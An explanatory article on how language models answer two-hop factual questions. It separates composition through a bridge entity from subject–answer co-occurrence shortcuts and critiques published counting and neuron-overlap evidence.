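# Subject–answer co-occurrence shortcuts in multi-hop factual questions

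## Two-hop questions and what a model needs to answer them

The answer to a two-hop question depends on two facts, the first of which identifies the subject of the second. An example is "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother's name was Lula. Researchers use these questions to test whether large language models can combine facts they learned separately. The results are hard to interpret because a model can also answer correctly without combining facts, if its training has linked the name in the question directly to the answer.

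Take a prompt that a model has to complete: "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics took place in the country of". Johansson, the American actress, was born in November 1984. Los Angeles hosted the Summer Games of 1984, so the right completion is "United States". Scarlett Johansson is the head entity, the one that the question names. The year 1984 is the bridge entity: it connects the two facts, and the question never mentions it. The United States is the answer entity. ("Entity" is a loose word here and covers people, places, songs and years alike.)

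These are usually written e1, e2 and e3. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats each relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another. Let r1 be "the birth year of" and r2 be "the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in". Then r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so the whole question is r2(r1(e1)) = e3, with r1 applied first. A function returns a single value, so Yang and colleagues used only relations with one answer or one clearly best-known answer. Because the Summer Games take place only every four years or so, the Johansson question would have no answer if she had been born in 1985.

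Each of the two facts is a single-hop fact, one that links two entities by one relation, and each has its own question:

- "Scarlett Johansson was born in the year" (1984)
- "In 1984, the Summer Olympics took place in the country of" (United States)

In this literature, a model "knows" a fact if it answers the single-hop question correctly. A model that knows both facts can still answer the two-hop question incorrectly. Ofir Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2023. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews later work and reports that the failures vary a good deal across domains and test settings.

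### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model learns facts by being trained to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula: training minimises the sum of −log P(x_i | x_<i), where x_i is the token at position i and x_<i is everything before it. The formula has no term for truth, but the weights come to encode facts because facts help with prediction. For example, a model whose weights encode Johansson's birth year will better predict the next biography that mentions it. Learning how often things appear in the text also improves prediction, and *PretrainRL* treats the uneven frequency of facts as a main source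 of models' false statements.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes an experimental model that is not trained to predict factual values and instead looks them up in an outside database by entity and relation. Anyone could open that database and find the entry for a birth year. An ordinary model has no such table, and it stores Johansson's birth year in the same weights that hold grammar and spelling.

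Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, compare learning facts to lossy compression. They say a model has memorised "Paris is the capital of France" if it can only reproduce that sentence, and knows the fact if it can use it under other wordings. To study how knowledge forms, they trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, birthplace and university, and tested it on phrasings it had not seen for that person. The model first learned the overall distribution of values, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then stalled, for longer when there were more people to learn about, before it began to connect individual people with their own attributes. This was a controlled setting, and real training text is far messier.

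### One pass through the layers

A model processes a prompt in a fixed number of stages called layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for readers outside the field. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates every vector. The vector at one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Within a layer, attention lets each position draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones, and the multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a probability for each possible next token. Each run through the layers gives one token, which the software adds to the text before running the model again to get another.

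Researchers have a fairly settled picture of how a model answers a single-hop question, which Zucchet and colleagues summarise. In the prompt "Scarlett Johansson was born in the year", early attention gathers the parts of the name into the hidden state at its last token. The multilayer perceptrons in the following layers act rather like a lookup keyed on the name and add what their weights store about her. Attention in a late layer then picks out the requested attribute, her birth year, and carries it to the end of the prompt.

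The two-hop question requires something like this twice, in the right order, within one run. By the word "born", the prompt contains enough to identify the bridge entity, so the state there could come to represent 1984. Later layers would then have to look up 1984 as a subject, and the last position would have to collect "United States". (The run only has to produce the first token of the answer, probably "United".) Recalling the bridge entity and then using it to reach the answer is called composition. When the model does this without writing out any intermediate step, it is called latent reasoning.

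The order matters because information moves only upwards through the layers. Suppose the state comes to represent 1984 at layer 20, but the weights that hold the list of Olympic hosts are in layer 15. The model has both facts but cannot connect them in that run. The number of layers also limits how many steps a model can take internally, according to theoretical and experimental work reviewed in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning in models (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

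Performance on multi-hop questions varies widely between models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt supplies every fact the model needs. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asks for a birth year that the model can find only by following one of those links. Guessing scores 33.3%. The largest standard models in the experiment, with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. Much stronger commercial models do better on longer chains. In *Think Fast* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50%, on a normalised scale, on questions of five and six hops with no written reasoning. The two tests use different tasks and models, so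 their scores are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that latent reasoning is neither easy nor impossible for these systems. An earlier experiment with invented facts, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), also had mixed results: the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

### Writing the bridge entity down

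Most of the difficulty goes away if the model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, it might write "Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984. The 1984 Summer Olympics were in Los Angeles, so the country is the United States."

Once the model has written "1984", the next run takes in the year at the bottom layer like any other token. All the layers are then available for the Olympics fact, including those that were too low to help when 1984 existed only as a hidden state. In effect, the model answers two single-hop questions in separate runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems by reading their written reasoning, makes the strong claim that written text is the only path by which information from later layers gets back to earlier ones in a standard model.

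A test of latent reasoning has to stop the model from writing intermediate steps. If the model is allowed to write "1984" first, a correct answer shows that it can do the two lookups one after the other, which is useful but isn't latent reasoning.

### What a model can learn from names that appear together

Two entities co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of training text. Studies define this stretch as a paragraph, a document or the sequence of tokens that the model processes at once, and the choice affects the counts. Co-occurrence doesn't depend on what the text says about the entities, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" count equally as co-occurrences of Paris and France.

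A model trained to predict the next word can do well by relying on this kind of regularity. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) demonstrated this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, using invented countries, cities and animals. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 pairs of facts, such as "the capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton is famous for its lion". One version of the training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other conveyed it indirectly by assigning a colour to each of several cities and then giving the colour of the country's capital, so that the true capital appeared beside the country no more often than the other cities did.

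After training on the plain statements, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered every simple question correctly. But it was about as likely to name the right city after "the capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is", so it had learned which words go together but little about how they are related. On two-hop questions such as "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?" it scored 38.8%. The same model trained on the indirect text scored 92.5%. The experiment used only twenty made-up pairs, whereas internet text states a well-known fact in many different wordings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why ordinary training does better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can pass both single-hop tests and often fail to combine the facts.

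Zhang and colleagues looked at entities inside one fact. The Johansson question raises the same possibility for the two ends of a chain. Biographies of Johansson say that she was born in New York City and is an American actress, and film coverage repeats this. Text that mentions her together with the 1984 Olympics must be very rare. A model trained on this text lowers its prediction error by making words related to the United States more likely after her name. When a question contains her name and asks for a country, that tendency may be enough to produce "United States", even if the model doesn't use the reference to 1984.

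This is a subject–answer shortcut, in which the model answers from a learned link between the head entity and the answer entity without using the bridge entity. The link may not depend on what the question asks, as in the case just described. It may also be the whole two-hop fact memorised in one piece, which could happen if an article mentioned that Johansson was born in the year America hosted the Games. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, think it highly plausible that a model forms such a direct connection when the two names appear in the same paragraph, but this is a hypothesis about training that needs separate evidence.

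Yang and colleagues think it unlikely that a single procedure determines a model's prediction. They expect a model to add up the contributions of several, from matching words that often appear together to real multi-hop reasoning. For example, "United States" could get some of its probability from 1984 and some from Johansson's nationality.

Researchers cannot separate these contributions from the output alone, so they intervene inside the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as saving internal states from a run on one prompt, writing them over the corresponding states in a run on another prompt, and observing how the output changes. In a simple case from Lincroft and colleagues, copying a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum can change the completion from "Rome" to "Paris", which shows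 that the copied state carried the information that determined the answer.

### Why the route matters when the answer is right

How a model reaches its answer affects whether it gets similar questions right, even if this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where the 1984 Olympics took place. Avril Lavigne, the Canadian singer, was also born in 1984, so the same question about her has the same bridge entity and the same answer. A model that goes through 1984 should get both questions right, provided it can recall her birth year. A model that relies on the link between a celebrity and her home country would answer "Canada" for Lavigne. It was right about Johansson only because she comes from the country that hosted the Games in the year she was born.

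The same coincidence can mislead a researcher. If a test set contains many questions like Johansson's, a model can score well with very little composition, and the score will look like evidence of latent reasoning. This mistake matters beyond benchmark rankings because evidence of latent reasoning would suggest, as Yang and colleagues point out, that a model can connect the facts in its weights instead of storing every combination of them separately.

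Direct links can also go out of date. Johansson's birth year and the host of the 1984 Games will not change, but other questions depend on facts that do. Ju and colleagues give the example of which continent will host the next Olympic Games. While the next host was Japan, a model could answer "Asia" by way of Japan or from a direct link between the next Games and Asia, and nobody could tell which from its answer. Once the next host is France, the answer should be "Europe", but a model that skips the country will still answer "Asia". Yang and colleagues see the same problem for knowledge editing, the practice of changing a single fact in a trained model, because correcting simple facts will never be enough if the model recalls complex facts whole instead of inferring them.

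## Direct association, stored composite fact and composition: how they differ

A model can reach the right answer to a two-hop question in at least four ways. They differ in which parts of the question the answer depends on, and in whether the bridge entity has anything to do with it. For the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Summer Olympics, the four routes are these:

- A bare association depends on the head entity and not on the relations. The model has learned that "United States" goes with Johansson, and it produces "United States" whichever country someone asks about. In symbols, the answer is some function b(e1).
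- A stored composite fact depends on the head entity and on the whole chain of relations, which the model treats as one relation. It holds an entry for Johansson under "host country of the Summer Games in the birth year of", and 1984 is nowhere in that entry. The answer is m(e1, r), where r is the fused relation.
- A relation–answer shortcut depends on the relations alone. The model names the country that most often completes a sentence about hosting the Summer Olympics, whoever the question is about. The answer is g(r), or g(r2) if only the second relation counts.
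- Composition goes through the bridge entity. The model recalls r1(e1) = 1984 and then uses 1984 to recall r2(1984) = United States.

The definition of a bare association has to let the question determine the kind of answer (here, a country) but nothing more, because a model that ignored the question could follow Johansson's name with "actress" as easily as with "United States". The definition also has to cover a model that answers with Johansson's country of birth, which is a real fact but involves a different relation from the one in the question.

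The two kinds of direct association, between the subject's name and the answer and between the question's wording and the answer, come from research on single facts. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) considered why a model gives a particular completion for "Barack Obama was born in". It might pick the place that appears most often with Obama's name, which is Chicago in their example (he was born in Honolulu), or the place that appears most often with the words "was born in". It might also repeat a sentence from its training text, which they call an exact match.

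Among the ways a model can recall a single fact, exact match is the most similar to a stored composite fact. It is brittle, and Elazar and colleagues expect it to fail on reworded questions. A composite fact could be just as brittle if the model has seen only one sentence about Johansson and the Games, or it could be as robust as any other fact the model knows. In both cases, the model answers without using 1984.

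### What different authors call a shortcut

The word "shortcut" covers several of these routes in the literature, and authors draw the line in different places.

Ju and colleagues write the shortcut as a triple (s1, r_mul, o_n): the head entity, the chain of relations taken as one composite relation, and the final answer. Because the triple includes the relation, it is a stored composite fact. The triple for Johansson and the Summer Games would not help with a question about the Winter Games. Yet much of their evidence is counts of how often the head and answer entities appear together, which do not record how a text relates the two. They also explain one example by direct association, saying that a model need not reason about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive because Twitter is strongly associated with the United States.

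*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the other definition, following Elazar and colleagues. The paper, by the same five researchers as Sohee Yang's earlier one on latent multi-hop reasoning, introduces SOCRATES, a test set from which they tried to remove every question open to shortcuts. Under this definition, a subject–object shortcut makes a model predict whatever often appears with the subject, or with part of the subject's name, "regardless of the relation semantics". A relation–object shortcut makes it predict whatever often appears with the wording of the relation, regardless of the subject.

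Yang and colleagues also give a general test, under which a model may be using a shortcut if it can answer correctly from only part of the question. Recalling a stored composite fact doesn't meet this condition, because the model needs both the name and the full chain of relations to find the fact. Taken literally, the test means that what Ju and colleagues formalise is not a shortcut in SOCRATES. In practice the difference matters little there, because Yang and colleagues drop every question whose head and answer entities appear in the same document in a very large collection of text. Any document that stated the composite fact would normally name both entities, so the filter would normally remove these questions too.

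*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a third definition, based on behaviour, in which a model takes a shortcut when it answers a multi-hop question correctly but gets one of the single-hop questions wrong. This is easy to measure, but it misses a model that knows Johansson's birth year and the 1984 host and still answers from her nationality. It also counts lucky guesses as shortcuts. Pan and colleagues use a still broader definition that includes habits unrelated to facts, such as treating arithmetic operations as if their order did not matter.

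Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, call processing "direct" or "idiomatic" when the model gets from the input to the final answer with no detectable sign of the intermediate entity. This label depends on what the detection method can find, and it doesn't separate a stored composite fact from a bare association. It may also cover a third route, a general mapping that takes many inputs straight to their answers without a separate entry for each.

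So figures for "shortcuts" in different papers may measure different things. In both Ju and colleagues' account and the SOCRATES paper, the model skips the bridge entity, but the two accounts differ on whether it also skips the relation.

### What each route predicts

The routes all give "United States" for Johansson, but they come apart when someone changes the question or the model. Four changes are useful.

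Removing the head entity turns the prompt into "In the year the person was born, the Summer Olympics took place in the country of". Swapping the second relation keeps Johansson but asks about the Winter Olympics, which in 1984 took place in Sarajevo, then in Yugoslavia. Changing the bridge fact means editing the model to give her birth year as 1988, when the Summer Games were in Seoul. The last change replaces the question with one of the same form whose head and answer entities never appeared together in the training text.

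| Change | Bare association | Stored composite fact | Relation–answer shortcut | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head entity | Loses the answer | Loses the answer | Still "United States" | Loses the answer |
| Swap the second relation (Winter Games) | Still "United States" | Has no entry to use | The most common Winter host | "Yugoslavia" |
| Change the bridge fact (born in 1988) | Still "United States" | Still "United States" | Still "United States" | "South Korea" |
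| Use a head and answer that never appeared together | Has no link to use | Has no entry to use | Right only if the answer is the common guess | Can be right |

Removing the head entity from the question separates the relation–answer shortcut from direct association, stored composite facts and composition, but it does not separate those three from one another, because they all need the entity's name.

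Changing the bridge fact separates composition from each of the other three, but only if the edit succeeded. A model can also keep its old answer for reasons unrelated to a direct link, which complicates knowledge-editing experiments.

Using a head and answer that never appeared together rules out both subject–answer routes, but a correct answer could still come from either composition or the relation–answer shortcut. For example, Ju and colleagues ask, "Who is the head of state of the country whose citizen is Jerry Rivers?" and expect the answer Donald Trump. The two names never appear together in the text they searched, so they conclude that a model has to work out Rivers's nationality first. But a model trained largely on English text could easily offer Trump as the head of state of an unnamed country. To rule that out, an experimenter would also have to ask the question without Rivers's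 name, which is why SOCRATES combines the two checks.

Swapping the second relation is the only one of the four changes that separates a bare association from a stored composite fact. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to a single fact in their experiment with invented countries, where a model named the same city after "is" and after "is not". On two-hop questions, the swap can also separate the other pairs under certain conditions. It distinguishes a stored composite fact from composition only if no training text stated the new combination. It distinguishes composition from a relation–answer shortcut only if the new answer is an unlikely guess, as Yugoslavia is because it hosted the Winter Games only once. A stored composite fact and a relation–answer shortcut are the hardest pair to separate this way, since a model with no stored answer to the new question will probably guess.

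The table also treats each route as working alone. Elazar and colleagues note that a model may rely on different heuristics for different inputs, and several routes may add to the probability of the same answer. Removing Johansson's name might halve the probability of "United States" and still leave it the most probable answer. An experimenter who records only the top answer would then attribute it to a relation–answer shortcut and miss the name's contribution.

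### Hard cases

#### Scarlett Johansson and the 1984 Games

This question is very poor for telling the routes apart. As the comparison with Avril Lavigne showed, Johansson's home country alone is enough to produce the answer. The United States has also hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a guess based on the relation alone could well produce it too. Only the stored composite fact seems an unlikely source, since few texts mention her and the 1984 Games together.

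The SOCRATES paper opens with the example, but Yang and colleagues' own rules exclude it. They drop questions about the host country of an event in someone's birth year if that country is also the person's country of birth or citizenship. This rule is about a second fact that happens to share the answer and does not depend on how often the names appear together.

#### The University of Washington

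A question might ask for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located. A model can infer the bridge entity, the United States, from the word "Washington" without knowing anything about the university, and might then recall that country's anthem. Or it might go straight from "Washington" to "The Star-Spangled Banner", which would be a bare association from part of a name, since the two probably appear together often.

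The inference through the country is difficult to classify. The model guesses the country correctly, then uses this bridge entity to find the anthem, so only the second step is composition. Swapping the second relation would not reveal the guess, because the same country would also lead to the right capital. Elazar and colleagues discuss the same kind of guess for single facts. They give the example of Enrico Fermi, whose Italian name makes Rome a sensible guess for his birthplace. They consider such a guess reasonable if the training text did not contain the fact, and a failure to generalise if it did.

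Yang and colleagues treat a question as closer to a single-hop one if a model can guess the answer from the name alone. They had two other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, guess the country from the name, and removed the question if either succeeded. The remaining names include Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, and the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

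#### The physics laureate of 1921

Turid Balke was born in 1921, and Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for that year. In an example from the SOCRATES paper, Qwen 2 72B answered the single-hop question about each fact correctly, and it also answered Einstein to the two-hop question of who won the prize for the year Balke was born. It also completed "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to" with Einstein, though that prompt contains no person or date. When the prompt kept the phrase about a birth year and left out only Balke's name, the model named Arthur Ashkin, who won in 2018.

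Yang and colleagues discard a question if either cut-down prompt produces the right answer, so they discard this one. This is cautious, because the check shows only that Qwen could have guessed Einstein, and it may well have gone through 1921 to answer the question about Balke.

Another example from the same model shows the risk more clearly. Asked who won the Masters golf tournament in the birth year of Mario Cuenca Sandoval, who was born in 1975, Qwen correctly answered Jack Nicklaus, then added that the year was 1966, when Nicklaus also won. Text that a model writes after its answer is not a record of how it reached that answer, but the wrong year gives little reason to think that Qwen composed the two facts.

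#### The 17th US president

"In what year was the 17th US president born?" has the form of a two-hop question, with Andrew Johnson as the bridge entity and 1808 as the answer. But writers introduce presidents by their number so often that "17th US president" is almost a second name for Johnson, much as "JFK" is for Kennedy. A model may resolve the phrase in its early layers, as it would any multi-word name, leaving what is effectively a single-hop question.

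This still satisfies the definition of composition, since the model recovers Johnson and uses him to find the year, but it is a weak test. The same two relations would be a harder test if the question described Johnson in a way that few texts do. The number of hops in a question therefore depends partly on what the model has learned to treat as a unit. Khandelwal and Pavlick hypothesize something similar, that the basic pieces are whatever a model represents well as a result of its training, and that it uses composition to handle the rest.

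#### Twitter's chief executive

Ju and colleagues counted 35,435 co-occurrences of "Twitter" and "United States of America" in Wikipedia. A model asked for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive could answer from that association or from a stored fact about the chief executive's nationality, perhaps learned from a news profile. Both can go out of date. If a Canadian took over and the model learned only the new name, it would switch to "Canada" only if it composed the answer by identifying the chief executive and then recalling that person's citizenship.

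To tell a bare association from a stored composite fact, one has to change the relation and keep the person the same. Elon Musk, who ran Twitter for some months in 2022 and 2023, is an American citizen born in South Africa. If a model answered "United States" both when asked for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive in that period and when asked for his birthplace, it would seem to be drawing on the company's home country. A stored fact about the chief executive's citizenship would give the model no particular reason to answer the same for the birthplace. SOCRATES avoids the company-to-chief-executive relation because it changes over time and the models being compared have training text from different dates.

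### Cambodia and its anthem

The Royal University of Law and Economics is in Cambodia, though its name doesn't indicate this. Qwen 2 72B correctly gave "Nokor Reach" as the anthem of the country where the university is based, and Yang and colleagues count this as a success. Suppose that inside the model the university's name brings up Cambodia, and Cambodia then brings up Nokor Reach, without anything like a search through a list of anthems. This could be described as composing two facts or as following a chain of associations.

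The argument for calling a two-hop answer composition, even without an explicit lookup, is that models have no list to consult for single facts either. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examines prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". It starts from an account in which the model forms an "argument", which would be the country, and passes it to an "implicit function" that yields the answer. That function consists of weights that turn one vector into another, and it could fairly be called an association that depends on the relation. If a two-hop answer doesn't count as composition because no explicit lookup took place, then a single-hop answer doesn't count as recalling a fact.

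The argument for calling it association starts from the possibility that the model retrieves Cambodia but doesn't use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reviews work which found that a model's higher layers often make no use of a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved. This would be unsurprising if, as Liu and colleagues propose, early layers recall a wide range of related knowledge, including knowledge for later hops, and later layers select what fits the question. On that account, the university's name and the word "anthem" might make Nokor Reach available without the model first retrieving Cambodia, and the order in which Cambodia and Nokor Reach appear would not show that one depends on the other. Their evidence comes from two small models and is strongest for three- and four-hop questions. In two-hop questions, they did not find the answer appearing before the bridge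 entity.

The anthem is also a poor test case, because "Nokor Reach" probably appears in little text except as the name of Cambodia's anthem. A model could therefore produce the name from an association with Cambodia that ignores the relation.

Interventions can settle most of this even if researchers disagree about what "lookup" means. An experimenter could replace the internal state that represents Cambodia with one that represents Laos. If the answer becomes "Pheng Xat Lao", the Laotian anthem, the model was using the bridge entity. If it stays "Nokor Reach", the representation of Cambodia was probably a by-product, or the model had another route to the answer. The experimenter could then keep the university and ask for the country's capital instead of its anthem, to test whether the answer also changes with the relation. A model that passes both tests composes facts in the sense that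 matters for editing and for unfamiliar combinations of facts, even if its mechanism is associative.

Not everyone would accept behaviour under intervention as decisive. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe a long-running dispute over whether compositional behaviour requires a compositional mechanism, and cite a survey in which researchers split over whether behavioural analysis is enough to judge a model. They expect a model that computes the intermediate entity to generalise better than one that does not, but they did not test this.

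One possible outcome fits none of the four routes neatly. The answer might change with the country but not with the relation, so that Laos produces something Laotian, while a question about the capital still produces the anthem. The model would then be making two bare associations in sequence. It would use the bridge entity but not the second relation, so it would not have combined the two facts. It would get Cambodia's anthem right only because the anthem was what it associated most strongly with Cambodia.

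## Does appearing together in training text create the direct link?

The usual explanation for subject–answer shortcuts is co-occurrence, and Ju and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test it on multi-hop questions. They counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared together, then compared the neurons a model relied on for questions with high and low counts.

### Counting the pairs

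The questions came from MQuAKE-CF-3K, a test set for knowledge editing with 1,000 questions each of two, three and four hops. For every question, Ju and colleagues counted the paragraphs that contained both the head entity and the final answer. They did this in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia and in a sample of about ten billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together, and some did so over 10,000 times. They give examples from both ends of the range:

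| Head entity | Final answer | What the question asks for | Wikipedia | Dolma sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | English | Language of its head of government | 42,754 | 21,279 |
| Twitter | United States of America | Citizenship of its chief executive | 35,435 | 205,862 |
| Fanta | Atlanta | Headquarters of its manufacturer | 25,834 | 72,910 |
| Jerry Rivers | Donald Trump | Head of state of his country | 0 | 0 |
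| Nick Rimando | London | Capital of the country where his sport began | 0 | 0 |

The counts from the two collections had a linear correlation of 0.74, which Ju and colleagues used to justify treating Wikipedia alone as a stand-in for a model's training text. But the match is loose. The Twitter pair is almost six times as common in the Dolma sample as in Wikipedia, and the Rhode Island pair is only half as common. A stand-in also wasn't strictly necessary, at least for GPT-J, the open six-billion-weight model in their neuron test, because it was trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection. Kang and Choi (2023) had already counted co-occurrences in the Pile in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*.

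Some of the counts also look wrong. Ju and colleagues report 25,834 Wikipedia paragraphs that mention both Atlanta and the soft drink Fanta, which is hard to believe. They do not say how they matched names, but a search for the letters "Fanta" would also find "Fantasy" and "Fantastic". They may also have counted whole articles rather than paragraphs, since their copy of Wikipedia had 6.41 million rows, close to the number of articles in the English edition.

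Even with perfect counts, the two-thirds figure would be hard to interpret. Ju and colleagues describe those questions as showing "various degrees of shortcuts", but the counts show only that some text contained both names. There is also no baseline. Rhode Island appears often with "English", but so presumably does every other American state, and many of those mentions will be of English settlers or English literature. To show that a pair is unusually close, one would have to compare its count with counts for the same head entity paired with other possible answers.

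### The neuron test

Ju and colleagues then looked inside GPT-J for signs that it treated frequent pairs differently. They reasoned that a model that answers a multi-hop question by recalling the individual facts should use many of the same neurons as when it answers the single-hop questions. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values a multilayer perceptron computes when updating a hidden state. They take the use of mostly different neurons as a sign of a shortcut.

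To find the neurons that matter for a question, they used Knowledge Neurons, a method that Damai Dai and colleagues published in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the question, with two solved examples in front of it, and note the probability that it assigns to the correct answer.
2. Pick one neuron, set it to zero, and raise it back to its normal value in 20 equal steps. At each step, calculate how steeply the probability of the correct answer changes with the neuron's value.
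3. Average the 20 slopes and multiply by the neuron's normal value to get its attribution.
4. Repeat for the other neurons, and keep those with an attribution above a threshold, normally 0.2. These are the "crucial" neurons.

In symbols, if w̄ is the neuron's normal value, m is the number of steps and P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has value w, then

Attr(w) = (w̄ / m) × Σ ∂P(k·w̄/m)/∂w, summed over k = 1 to m.

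This approximates an integral, and the result is roughly the answer's probability with the neuron at its normal value minus its probability with the neuron set to zero. For example, if the answer has a probability of 0.45 with the neuron and 0.10 without it, the attribution is about 0.35 and the neuron counts as crucial.

The last step compares the two kinds of question. Let N_T be the set of crucial neurons for the single-hop questions and N_mul the set for the multi-hop question. The overlap is

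O = |N_T ∩ N_mul| / |N_T|,

the share of the single-hop neurons that the model also uses for the multi-hop question. Ju and colleagues calculated O for pairs that co-occur at most ten times and for pairs that co-occur more often. They did this once with a prompt that asks for the answer straight away ("few-shot") and once with a prompt that has the model write out its reasoning first. They also tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 on 500 randomly chosen questions.

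| Prompt | Co-occurrences | O at threshold 0.1 | O at 0.2 | O at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 10 or fewer | 3.09% | 3.41% | 7.67% |
| Few-shot | More than 10 | 2.40% | 2.89% | 6.76% |
| Chain of thought | 10 or fewer | 3.01% | 3.61% | 8.08% |
| Chain of thought | More than 10 | 2.73% | 3.46% | 7.82% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence strengthens shortcuts, because overlap is lower for frequent pairs. They also conclude that models use shortcuts more when they have to answer immediately, because overlap is higher with chain of thought.

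### How much the overlap figures can bear

The differences are very small. At the main threshold, frequent pairs have an overlap 0.52 percentage points lower than rare pairs with the few-shot prompt, and 0.15 points lower with chain of thought. The paper gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller gap is meaningful, but frequent pairs have lower overlap in all six comparisons. The conclusion about chain of thought is less consistent, because at a threshold of 0.1 the rare pairs have slightly less overlap with chain of thought (3.01%) than without it (3.09%).

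Ju and colleagues' definition of N_T also conflicts with their explanation for the low overlap. They define N_T as the intersection of the crucial neurons for all the single-hop questions. But they say the overlap is low because the single-hop set is about ten times larger than the multi-hop set, and that it is larger because it comes from two to four questions. Adding questions can't make an intersection larger, so this explanation makes sense only if they pooled the neurons, which would make N_T a union.

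If N_T is a union, the difference in size between the two sets puts a low ceiling on O. Suppose the single-hop questions have 1,000 crucial neurons between them and the multi-hop question has 100. Even if all 100 also appear in the single-hop set, O is only 10%. An overlap of 3.41% would then be about a third of the maximum, and so less alarming than it sounds. The ceiling would also fall as the number of hops rises, because more hops bring in more single-hop neurons. If the frequent pairs came from longer chains, their overlap would be lower for that reason alone, and the published figures do not separate the questions by length.

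Low overlap has other possible causes. Ju and colleagues mention that crucial neurons may reflect a question's wording and grammar as well as the facts behind it, and multi-hop questions are worded differently from single-hop ones. Composition itself might also produce low overlap. A model that has to find the bridge entity first can only use it in later layers, so it may recall the second fact with different neurons from the ones it uses when the question names the bridge entity. High overlap does not show composition either, because the last single-hop question has the same answer as the multi-hop question, so neurons that promote "United States" would appear in both sets.

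The chain-of-thought comparison has a further weakness. Ju and colleagues measure the neurons at the line that begins "Answer:", but in the solved examples the written reasoning has already stated the final answer before that line. The model may just be copying a name from a few words earlier, and the neurons it uses for copying are weak evidence of whether it looked up the facts one by one.

According to Pan and colleagues, Ju and colleagues trace failures to "shortcut neurons" that encode a direct link between the first and last entities. The overlap test cannot identify such neurons, because it shows only that two kinds of question share few neurons. The claim about shortcut neurons has to rest on a separate experiment, in which Ju and colleagues erased neurons from edited models.

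### What a co-occurrence count leaves out

Counting name matches is a noisy way to measure how often two entities appear together. Wikipedia might refer to the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". A search for the full name misses these mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. It labelled the entities in English Wikipedia using the site's hyperlinks and two automatic tools. One tool links names to entities, and the other works out what words like "he" and "the team" refer to. The study then compared these labels with text searches for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each passage referred to the entity.

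Their method found more correct passages than each of the text searches for at least 66% of the entities. The precision of the text searches also fell as they returned more passages. For one search that ignored capital letters and included aliases, 27% of the passages were correct, compared with over 97% for the labels. Adding aliases did more harm than good overall, so trying to correct a count by searching for every nickname can make it worse.

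Even with more accurate counts, frequent pairs would still differ from rare pairs in other ways, which is a bigger problem. Entities in frequent pairs tend to be famous, so a model is more likely to know the single-hop facts about them. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 small models on their labelled text, the largest with a billion weights, and tested them on single-hop questions. The number of training passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than how often either appeared alone or how many people visited their Wikipedia pages. The largest model got 66% right when the two entities appeared together often and 7.4% overall.

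Text that mentions both the subject and the answer of a two-hop question probably also contains the single-hop facts that link them. For example, a paragraph that mentions Fanta and Atlanta will probably also mention the Coca-Cola Company, which connects the two. The paragraph adds to the subject–answer count, and the model can also learn from it who makes Fanta and where that company is based. Accuracy on the two-hop question would then rise with the subject–answer count even in a model that always answered by combining the two facts.

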